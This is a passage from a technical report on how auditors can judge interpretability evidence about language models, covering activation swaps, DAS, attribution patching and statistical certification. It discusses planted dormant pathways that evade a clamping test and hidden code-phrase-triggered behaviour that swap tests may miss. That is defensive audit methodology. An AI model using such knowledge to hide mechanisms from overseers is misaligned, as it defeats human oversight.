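The clamping test would also have missed many cases. In models with planted pathways, the threshold of 1 detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single units, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test examines only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would also miss a dormant pathway through attention or at another position. The low figures are therefore good evidence against dormant pathways that push individual MLP neurons at the last position out of range, but almost no evidence against other kinds.

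### Error rates from planted cases

An assessor can take a miss rate from these experiments, but only for a specific kind of pathway. The clamping test with a threshold of 1 misses between 6% and 20% of pathways visible in single units, and at least 97% of pathways that keep every neuron in range. An average of the two figures would be meaningless because it would depend on how many pathways of each kind Liu and Chen happened to plant.

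Suppose that 100 of 1,000 successful swaps rely on a dormant pathway, so 10% are wrong before testing, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If all 100 pathways are visible and the test catches 90, then 10 of the remaining 910 successes are wrong, or 1.1%. If all 100 pathways keep their neurons in range and the test catches one, then 99 of the remaining 999 are wrong, or 9.9%. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence when the pathways are visible.

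The false-alarm rate is harder to establish. It would be at most 0.8% if none of the ordinary successes in unmodified models relied on a dormant pathway, because every flag among them would then be a false alarm. If some did rely on one, the rate would be lower. This estimate covers only two kinds of sentence and a third task, indirect object identification, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

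The 81–100% figures in the gender task are not a false-acceptance rate for DAS either. Liu and Chen planted pathways that were easy to exploit, and nobody knows how often training produces similar ones. The figures are also percentages of swaps, whereas a false-acceptance rate would be the percentage of models in which the complete procedure approved the wrong mechanism.

An assessor with access to the weights could obtain such a count for the model under assessment. Someone independent of the provider would plant pathways in some copies of the model, leave others unchanged, and give them all to the people running the swap procedure without saying which is which. If the procedure reports the planted pathways as the model's ordinary mechanism, the assessor has good reason to reject its result on the original model as well. If it never makes that mistake, the test shows only that it can rule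 out these particular pathways. The copies should therefore include the design that keeps every neuron in range, because otherwise a provider could pass by adding a clamping test that cannot detect that design.

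## Choosing the location of the swap

The location of an activation swap affects what the result can show. Swapping too much of the network will reproduce the source input's answer whatever the mechanism is, while swapping too little may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the variable being tested nearby. The location also affects how strong the evidence from a learned direction is, because distributed alignment search (DAS) can produce large effects at places where swapping the whole state does almost nothing.

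### By hypothesis, by sweep or by gradient

The easiest way to choose a site is to take it from earlier work. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models. Its tests of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small covered only the attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified. If a provider names the site before running any swaps, a high score cannot come from trying many sites and keeping the best. But a failed test at a wrongly chosen site gives little evidence about the rest of the model.

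A sweep tries many sites in turn. On their other tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched every layer, but only at a few hand-picked token positions, such as the last token of a multiple-choice question and the letter of the correct answer. The correct letter's position changes when the question gets longer, so they let the site move with the token.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at the best layer can differ a lot from the average over layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, DAS found the carried digit in two-digit addition with an IIA of 66% at the best layer and 52% on average. A provider who reports only the 66% has selected the highest-scoring layer and needs to correct for that selection.

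Full sweeps take a lot of compute. For a 50-token prompt in Alpaca, trying all 1,600 combinations of layer and position on 100 input pairs takes 160,000 altered runs. Testing each neuron separately would take 655 million. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these swaps at once.

### What the gradient misses

Attribution patching uses the gradient, which says how fast an output score M would change if an activation changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component. Write $a_b$ and $a_s$ for a component's activation on the base and source inputs. The estimate is

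$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a_s - a_b)$$

The gradient estimate treats the score as a linear function of the activation between its base and source values. Suppose the score is the square of an activation that is 1 on the base input and 3 on the source input. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activations differ by 2, so the estimated effect is 4. An exact swap changes the score from 1 to 9, so the actual effect is 8.

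Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact swaps in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was 7% of the range of true effects on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B and 69% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20% on indirect object identification and 53% on factual recall. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, so inspecting the component itself does not show whether its estimate is reliable.

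Errors of this size can lead researchers to overlook important sites. One attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact swaps but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who used attribution patching to shortlist 20 heads, then ran exact swaps only on those, would not have tested this head.

Zhang and Wang propose to screen all components with attribution patching, flag the doubtful estimates and correct only those. They score reliability by comparing the estimate with the next term of the approximation, which measures curvature. In the squaring example, both are 4, so the score is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the two gives the right answer, 8.

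In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The correction can also fail. On indirect object identification in the same model, a single correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%, although splitting it into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

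Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component with a large effect does not necessarily have a large error in its estimate. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They therefore used some of their exact swaps on a sample drawn evenly from high-ranked and low-ranked components, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample. On single prompts, this left up to 26% less error than using the same compute to swap only the components with the largest estimates.

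An assessor can accept attribution patching for deciding where to look. But every site the claim depends on needs exact swaps, and so does a random sample of the sites the approximation ranked low. If that sample contains large effects, the search has missed part of the mechanism.

Exact swaps at single sites measure what each site does by itself, but a list of such sites does not yet describe a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit and ranked its internal connections by swapping them exactly, one at a time. The AUROC for separating connections in the circuit from those outside it was only 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.71 to 0.81 for gradient methods for connections. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain the poor result. But they also note that measuring connections separately may not predict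 what several of them do together.

### Complete and partial cuts

Suppose one layer of the addition network holds S at site L and c at another position. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 7, 4) as source, swapping L alone gives 14, as before. Swapping the entire layer replaces both numbers and gives 11 + 4 = 15, the network's answer for the source input. The full swap would also give 15 if the network computed a + c first or had memorised every sum, because the later layers receive only this layer's output.

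Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a site a complete cut because fixing its states fixes the output. All the positions of one layer form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same length and their positions line up. The readout, which is the last layer's vector at the last position, is also a complete cut. A whole-state swap at a complete cut always reproduces the source answer in full. If a developer reports that swapping all of layer 12 transfers a behaviour completely, the result does not localise the behaviour, because the same would be true of any behaviour and any layer.

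Swapping the state at a single position in a layer can show where information is, but it may capture only some of that information, because the output usually depends on other positions too. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the paired review, the adjective and the verb are negative, so the expected next word changes from "great" to "terrible". They measure each swap against the total effect, which is the change in the log odds of the two answers when the whole input changes. At layer 2, swapping the state at either the adjective or the verb moves the output about half as far as swapping the whole layer. In later layers, the sentiment information has moved to the last word of the prompt, and a swap at the adjective has much less effect.

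A partial cut can even move the output by more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, swapping the whole states at the adjective and the verb together gave 120% of the total effect at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. This can happen because the altered run mixes the two inputs, and its output need not fall between the outputs of the original runs. The effect of a learned direction at a partial cut should therefore be compared with the measured effect of a whole-state swap at the same site, rather than with 100%.

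### How a part can exceed the whole

DAS swaps only part of a state, yet it often changes the output more than swapping all of it. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, scores methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how far their swaps move the log odds. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the median ratio of the published DAS scores to those of whole-state swaps is between two and three at every model size. Tigges and colleagues, also in 2024, reported that swapping a single learned direction for sentiment at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%. Swapping the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%, because they form a complete cut.

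The learned direction may owe its effect to something other than isolating the concept and leaving out interfering material, as a small example suggests. Suppose that a state has two coordinates and that the output is the first plus 3 times the second. The base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (5, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 5, and swapping the whole state changes the output by 4. The input never changes the second coordinate.

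The next swap replaces only the part of the state along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two states differ by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 along this direction, so the swap adds 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92) to the base state. The output rises by 1.44 + 3 × 1.92 = 7.2, almost twice the rise from swapping the whole state.

| What the experimenter swaps | Change to the state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| the direction (0.6, 0.8) | (1.44, 1.92) | +7.2 |
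| the direction (0.8, −0.6) | (2.56, −1.92) | −3.2 |
| the whole state | (4, 0) | +4.0 |

The two directions are at right angles and together make up the whole state, so their effects add up to 4, the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping only the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an effect 3.2 larger because it moves the second coordinate to 1.92, a value that no input produces. Swapping the whole state also swaps the other direction, which moves that coordinate back and cancels the extra 3.2.

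Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds generally to first order, that is, as long as the output responds to changes in the state roughly like a straight line. Write Δ for the difference between the source and base states, w for the gradient of the output score, and d for a direction of length 1. The effect of swapping along d is

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For any full set of directions at right angles, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts, taken together, push the output back. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

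$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

In the example, this is 8.3. The maximum equals the whole-state effect only if w and Δ point the same way, and in real models they rarely do. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout between the average change in the state and the direction the output depends on. At that angle, according to the formula, swapping along one direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole state.

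### What the training objective contributes

The training objective determines where DAS ends up within the range of effects the network makes possible. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so training favors a larger effect even after the swap has matched the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout, where the whole-state effect is known exactly, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the total effect. They then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss, using the total effect as the target. The median difference between the resulting DAS effect and the total effect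 was 3%.

They mapped the internal sites of six small models. The change of input reached 18,221 sites, and at 16,489 of them cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than a whole-state swap. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state swaps showed no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap at one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these 4,300 sites was 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43. An auditor who saw only the DAS effects might take some of these sites for part of the mechanism.

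Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. Swapping along a learned direction can make later positions attend more strongly to the altered site than they do after a whole-state swap. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their summed effect.

Changing the objective again, this time to a squared error, removed most of the excess, but only when the target was the whole-state effect measured at the site. DAS then produced an effect close to that target. When the target was the total effect, DAS still overshot at single sites, because no single site produces all of it. This is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess, but an auditor learns nothing new about the site from the close match, because the experimenter supplied the number that DAS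 reproduced.

Of the two published examples, the CausalGym result holds up much better than the sentiment score. The released CausalGym code passes the base and source positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and retrained DAS at five model sizes, and it still exceeded whole-state swaps on all 19. Its lead mostly disappears on selectivity, another of the benchmark's measures, which subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state swaps on the median task at only two of nine model sizes. A re-run of the original sentiment code gave 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85% to 137%, so the published 109.8% may just be variation around 100%.

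### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect do three things.

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state swap at the same site, with a confidence interval. Use the site alone or together with one other part of the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect on the training pairs. At a complete cut, the answer is the total effect and needs no separate measurement.
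2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned swap with attention frozen. The check takes at most five altered runs per test pair and no training, so the compute it needs doesn't justify omitting it. The table gives their results for the film review as multiples of the total effect.

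| Site | Whole-state swap | Learned direction | Ratio | Share of learned effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 89% |
| second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none | 88% |
| readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |

Swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 passes on about a tenth of the total effect, and the same swap at "sweet" in layer 8 passes on five times as much. Yet "cherished" at layer 10 would be the most important site within the sentence if judged by the learned effect alone.

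The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot confirm a mechanism. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the diagonal swap through the idle unit has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The check would catch their MLP direction in GPT-2, which had a large effect although swapping the whole vector had almost none. It would also flag an excess effect for the residual-stream direction that they considered faithful.

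Swapping the whole state is also a fair reference only when the predicted answer is the source input's own answer. When a layer of the addition network holds both S and c, swapping S alone gives the right answer, 14. Swapping the whole layer has a larger effect but gives the wrong answer, because it also replaces c.

### Which methods locate variables best

MIB compares how well methods separate one variable from the others at a site. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter there. Each swap is meant to change only the position or only the letter. Mueller and colleagues excluded inputs that the model got wrong and scored most tasks by IIA.

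DAS did best overall, ahead of methods that learn which existing units to swap, either neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a state as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features located variables no better than neurons did, although sparse autoencoders were popular partly because their features seemed easier to interpret. The table shows the average IIA over layers in Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets.

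| Method | Letter of the answer | Position of the answer | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 90% (99%) | 78% (93%) | 52% (66%) |
| selected neurons | 85% (98%) | 57% (66%) | 52% (64%) |
| selected autoencoder features | 74% (99%) | 56% (66%) | 41% (60%) |
| whole state | 74% (100%) | 49% (69%) | 35% (46%) |

Swapping the whole state reached 100% for the letter at its best layer, so DAS could not improve on it. DAS did far better for the position, and part of that advantage is legitimate because the same state also carries the letter in many layers.

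No method found the carried digit reliably. With 17 + 25 as base and 30 + 47 as source, the swap should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced this kind of change in about two thirds of cases at the best layer of Llama and in 37% of cases in Gemma-2 2B. The scores do not show whether the search missed the right site or these models do not add by carrying.

Using accuracy scores does not remove the problem of excess either. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than swapping the whole state at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where it had a larger effect. If swapping the whole state already gives the right answer for every pair, accuracy cannot show an excess even if one exists.

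MIB includes RAVEL, a benchmark on facts about cities, where a swap should change one attribute, such as the country, and leave others, such as the language, alone. A whole-state swap changes everything the state holds about the city, so its low scores on RAVEL are not evidence that the site lacks the attribute.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report later MIB results from a competition in which one team entered two versions of DAS with non-linear steps added. For the country attribute on RAVEL in Llama, both versions raised the average IIA from 58% to 70%. For the carried digit, the one version the team entered scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but warn that the method may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. An assessor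 should not accept the higher scores as evidence of better localisation until somebody has run the same search on an untrained Llama, given what Sutter and colleagues achieved with non-linear maps on untrained models.

### Backup components

A network may do the same job in more than one place. Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, and others that normally contribute little but take over when the first ones are disabled. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

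Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit difference by just 1. If the experimenter holds B at its ordinary value during the intervention, the logit difference falls by the full 3.

The relevant number depends on the claim. A provider who says that A supplies the signal in ordinary runs should freeze B and report 3. A provider who says that disabling A makes the model safe has to let B respond, and most of the behaviour then remains. Swaps may trigger less self-repair than removals, because they replace the signal with another normal one, so backup components have no missing signal to compensate for. An assessor should not assume this, but can check it by running the swap with and without later components frozen.

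### Testing what the hypothesis leaves out

Swaps at a named site test the hypothesis's claims about that site. They leave everything else at its base value, so they cannot show whether other parts of the network are as irrelevant as the hypothesis implies. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests this directly. The experimenter replaces activations throughout the network with values from other inputs, wherever the replacement should make no difference under the hypothesis, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

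For the addition network, the claim might be that L holds S, that site K holds c, and that nothing else matters. Suppose the network also keeps a copy of c at site M and averages the two copies. Every swap at L still gives the predicted answer, because both copies of c stay at their base value.

To scrub the base input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter takes L's activation from (2, 1, 8), which has the same S, and K's from an input with the same c, such as (6, 0, 3). M is supposed to be irrelevant, so its activation can come from any input, such as (5, 5, 9). The hypothesis fails because the output should remain 6 but becomes 3 + (3 + 9)/2 = 9.

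Causal scrubbing is therefore a valuable addition to ordinary swaps when testing any claim that a mechanism is complete. But neither method can show whether L holds S or holds a and b separately, since filling L from (2, 1, 8) gives a sum of 3 either way.

### Localisation and editing

The place where swaps locate a fact in a model may not be the best place to edit it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They disrupted the model's processing of a prompt with noise, restored one internal state at a time, and looked for the states that brought the right answer back. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing results with the success of edits at different layers and found that the tracing did not predict where editing would work best.

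The tracing may still have been right, because an edit can overwrite a fact at a place where the model does not normally look it up, much as DAS can change the output from sites where whole-state swaps have no effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of location. If a provider removes a harmful behaviour by editing layer 8, the behaviour may still have come from another layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz also raise the possibility that a safety edit suppresses a behaviour by a route the model does not use for it, and leaves the model's own route in place. Nobody has tested how often that happens.

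### Reading a null result

A swap that changes nothing is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. The information may be at another position, or the network may store it in two places. Suppose a network answers "true" if either of two copies of a variable is true, and both copies are true in the base input and false in the source input. Swapping one copy has no effect because the other is still true, but swapping both changes the answer. Swapping one copy also changes the answer if the base and source are exchanged, because one true copy is enough. Tests are therefore more informative if they run each pair in both directions and swap sites together as well as separately.

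Nobody can test every combination of sites, and the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz use adds only one other region, so it would miss an effect that needs three. Complete cuts, such as all the positions in a layer, cannot localise an effect, but they can help show that single-site swaps have missed one. Suppose that a provider changes only the applicant's sex in pairs of CVs, and the hiring model's score changes. The whole change must pass through every layer. If no single-position swap in some layer shows an effect, the information is spread over several positions in that layer, and the provider cannot claim that the model ignores the applicant's sex.

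If the score never changes, these pairs have no effect to localise, and ordinary testing has already shown this. The provider should still report how large an effect the test could have missed. For example, the whole-state effect at the second "I" in the film review was at most 0.0004 of the total, which is far more informative than "not significant".

Such a bound applies only to the inputs used to establish it, because a swap can transplant only what the source run contains. If a model behaves differently after a particular code phrase, and neither the base nor the source input includes that phrase, swaps at every site may fail to reveal the mechanism that responds to it.

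## How many swaps, on which inputs, and with what uncertainty

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.95 is an average over the inputs and swaps chosen for the test. A provider who wants to generalize beyond them has to state which larger population of inputs and swaps they represent, and how far the average over that population could be from 0.95. The choice of population determines what the claim means and can change the score far more than sampling error does.

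### The swap distribution is part of the claim

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a swap score as an expected value,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

where D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing either D or Π changes the quantity that the experimenter is estimating.

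Asiaee's July 2026 preprint demonstrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. He made smaller versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. Each smaller network takes the place of the high-level causal model, so it should give the same answer as the original after the same swap. For each test, he drew a base image and a source image, then swapped each of the 256 units independently with a fixed probability.

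| How Asiaee reduced the network | Agreement, swap probability 0.1 | Agreement, swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| dropped the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| merged units by fitted formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| dropped units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A swap probability of 0.1 replaces about 26 units on average, and 0.5 replaces 128. Both scores in the top row are correct, but they support very different claims, so a report of 0.990 is incomplete without the swap probability.

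The bottom row is more worrying because a network that lost half its units at random still scores 0.954 under mild swaps, enough to pass a threshold of 0.90. Mild swaps probably leave the base image's answer unchanged in both networks most of the time, and the networks then agree whether or not the reduction makes sense. An assessor should therefore ask for the score of a random reduction under the same swap distribution.

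### How many swaps a given margin requires

If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a sufficient sample size:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the margin on either side of the measured score, and δ is the accepted probability that the true score lies outside that margin. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 swaps after rounding up. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445 swaps, because dividing the margin by five multiplies the sample size by 25.

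The formula is cautious because it allows for the most variable results possible. Results vary much less when nearly all swaps succeed. With 738 swaps and a score of 0.95, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.016. If each swap is scored as pass or fail, a laboratory can also calculate an exact binomial interval.

It is easy to overlook that pairs sharing an input are not independent. If a laboratory forms 756 ordered pairs from 28 inputs, each input appears in 54 of the pairs, so one untypical input can affect 7% of the results. For the same reason, the million pairs that Geiger and colleagues drew from 1,000 examples in 2021 are much weaker evidence about new sentences than a million independent pairs would be.

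Searching many sites and reporting the best one also inflates the measured IIA. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 token positions in each of Alpaca's 32 layers, or 640 sites, with 100 swaps at each. If every site has a true IIA of 0.50 and the errors are independent, the best one will still score about 0.65 on average. Reporting an ordinary confidence interval for that site would make a chance result look like a real effect.

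The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of comparisons. With 640 sites, the sample size for a margin of 0.05 becomes ln(2 × 640 / 0.05) / 0.005, or about 2,030 swaps per site. All 640 intervals then hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, so the interval for the best site is still valid after the experimenter selects it. If the experimenter also tried four algorithms at each site, there are 2,560 comparisons and the sample size rises to about 2,310. The number of swaps per site grows slowly with the number of comparisons, but even at 2,030 per site, 640 sites require 1.3 million swaps.

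Searching on one set of inputs and testing the winning site on another is usually more efficient. The final test needs 738 swaps however many sites the provider searched, as long as the provider doesn't change the site, the algorithm or the alignment map after the new inputs arrive. If the provider sees a poor result and returns to the search, the new inputs become part of the search.

### Stopping when the result looks good

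Hoeffding's interval, like any fixed-sample interval, is valid for one look at the data. Suppose a laboratory plans 1,000 swaps but calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every 100, and stops as soon as the interval lies above the pass mark. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true score. If the average is roughly normal, the probability that at least one of the ten intervals misses is about 19%, not 5%.

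A confidence sequence solves this problem by letting the laboratory check the score after every swap and stop whenever it likes. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. Asiaee's simplest version gives the n-th check an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and these add up to the total error allowance, δ. With this version, 738 swaps give a margin of 0.109 instead of 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,170 swaps.

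A version that uses fewer resources works like a series of bets. To test whether the disagreement rate could be as high as 10%, the laboratory starts with a capital of 1 and bets on agreement. With a bet of one half, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate is 10%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does, the laboratory can reject that rate. Sixty-two agreements in a row are enough, and a single disagreement raises the required number of agreements to 74.

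Asiaee adjusts the size of the bets as results arrive. For the reduced network that scored 0.990, he needed 64 forward passes (runs of the network) to establish agreement of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 using the simpler sequence. At a threshold of 0.95, the numbers were 252 and 6,888. But his method also needed 64 passes for the original network with no units removed, where agreement is perfect. Such a small number is possible only when disagreements are very rare.

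The number of passes needed rises steeply when agreement is near the threshold. In one experiment, a reduced network with an agreement of 0.917 needed 4,725 passes to clear 0.90. In five other runs on the same network, the median was 1,217 passes and the middle half ranged from 763 to 3,263. An assessor planning a test should allow for the unfavourable runs and treat "not certified" as a lack of evidence rather than proof that the score is too low.

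Asiaee checked the intervals by repeating the procedure 500 times with an experimenter who looked every 10 samples and stopped at the first favourable exclusion. He reports that the betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs, with the lowest figure coming from a 90% interval. With repeated looks, the 95% interval contained the true value in 96.6% of runs and the 99% interval in 99.2%. Coverage was therefore at least as high as stated, although he tested the method on only one reduced digit network.

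### Looking for failures without distorting the score

An auditor who finds a failure will want to try more swaps like it. A plain average over the resulting sample exaggerates the failure rate, because the auditor deliberately collected failures. Asiaee corrects this with weights. The auditor draws interventions from a mixture,

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}, \qquad w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

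where $\tilde{q}$ favours suspected failures and w is the weight of each result in the average.

Suppose 1% of the swaps in the stated population use a source input that contains a negation, and the proposed algorithm fails on exactly those. With α = 0.5 and a $\tilde{q}$ that picks only swaps with negations, about 505 of 1,000 sampled swaps will have one, so the unweighted failure rate will be about 50.5%. Each of these swaps has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, which brings the weighted rate to about 1%, the population's true rate. The auditor also has about 505 failures to study, whereas 1,000 swaps drawn directly from the population would give about ten.

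The guarantee covers the choice of intervention, which in a swap test can include the source input. The auditor must still draw base inputs independently from the stated population, so a deliberate search for problematic base prompts needs a separate analysis. The auditor must also choose each sampling rule before seeing its result.

In Asiaee's own comparison, seeking out failures did not reduce the median number of samples needed. Showing that a poor reduction scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 samples with ordinary sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, though the latter needed fewer samples in three of five matched runs. Showing that a good reduction scored above 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. The poor reduction failed in nearly half of all swaps, so there was little need to search for failures. The comparison doesn't show how the method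 performs when failures are rare, which is when an auditor would most want to use it.

### A certified score for three heads

Asiaee also tested circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He ran the model on a clean prompt, which it completes correctly, and on a corrupted version of that prompt. He then copied the activations of chosen attention heads from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the gap in logit difference between the two runs this closed.

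| Heads restored | Average recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

At the 0.90 threshold, three heads pass almost as quickly as thirteen, but Kevin Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads to describe the mechanism. The three heads are name movers, which copy the right name to the output late in the computation. Their clean activations already contain the results of the earlier heads that determine which name to copy. Restoring them brings back the answer without showing how the model computed it, so a certified recovery of 0.90 does not establish that the mechanism is complete.

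The score also can't distinguish prompts on which the patch makes the answer much worse from prompts on which it does nothing. Asiaee's intervals require bounded values, so he counts any recovery below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. An assessor should ask how many results the experimenter clipped at each end. Asiaee describes the method as a solution to estimation, not to the separate problem of whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

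*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, the synthetic ones, which researchers had built into models, met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Recovery is mainly evidence of the first property, so a provider who claims to have found the whole circuit and nothing else should also report tests of the other two.

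### Choosing the corrupted input

A swap can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Replacing Mary with Alice shows where the model represents the name. Exchanging John and Mary throughout the prompt shows where the model represents which name is the right answer, but not where it represents that name's position, because the right answer still comes second. Replacing the second John with a third name finds the components that respond to the repetition. None of these changes will reveal a component that only detects that the next word should be a name.

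They recommend narrow changes for exploring a model. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies every variable in it. This is good advice for an audit, because a provider could otherwise choose the one corruption that makes its circuit look complete.

Corrupting a prompt with random noise avoids having to write a second prompt, but the results then depend on the amount of noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that with slightly less noise than a well-known fact-tracing experiment used, the model could still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that their search selected different components when they varied the noise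 level in GPT-2 small. The variability of the overlap between circuits peaked at a noise level of about 0.2.

### Choosing what to measure

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploration, because most components add roughly the same amount to it whatever its starting value. The change in a probability depends on where it starts. If the model is choosing between two answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.7%. Measured by probability, a component can therefore look important or trivial depending on how confident the model already was.

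The logit difference can also mislead. A model running on a corrupted prompt often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model raises the logit difference by making all answers more equal, without restoring any knowledge of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

They accept accuracy as a reasonable measure for confirming a mechanism, since whether the model gets the answer right is often what matters. IIA is an accuracy measure, so it does not capture partial effects like the one in the dispute over GPT-2's MLP direction.

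In Asiaee's tests on digit networks, the choice of measure made no detectable difference at swap probabilities up to 0.2. At 0.5, the result was 0.674 when he counted matching answers and 0.578 when he used a bounded version of the KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions, and the intervals did not overlap. A provider who picks the measure after seeing both results is therefore reporting the better of two tests.

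### When a component's effect depends on the others

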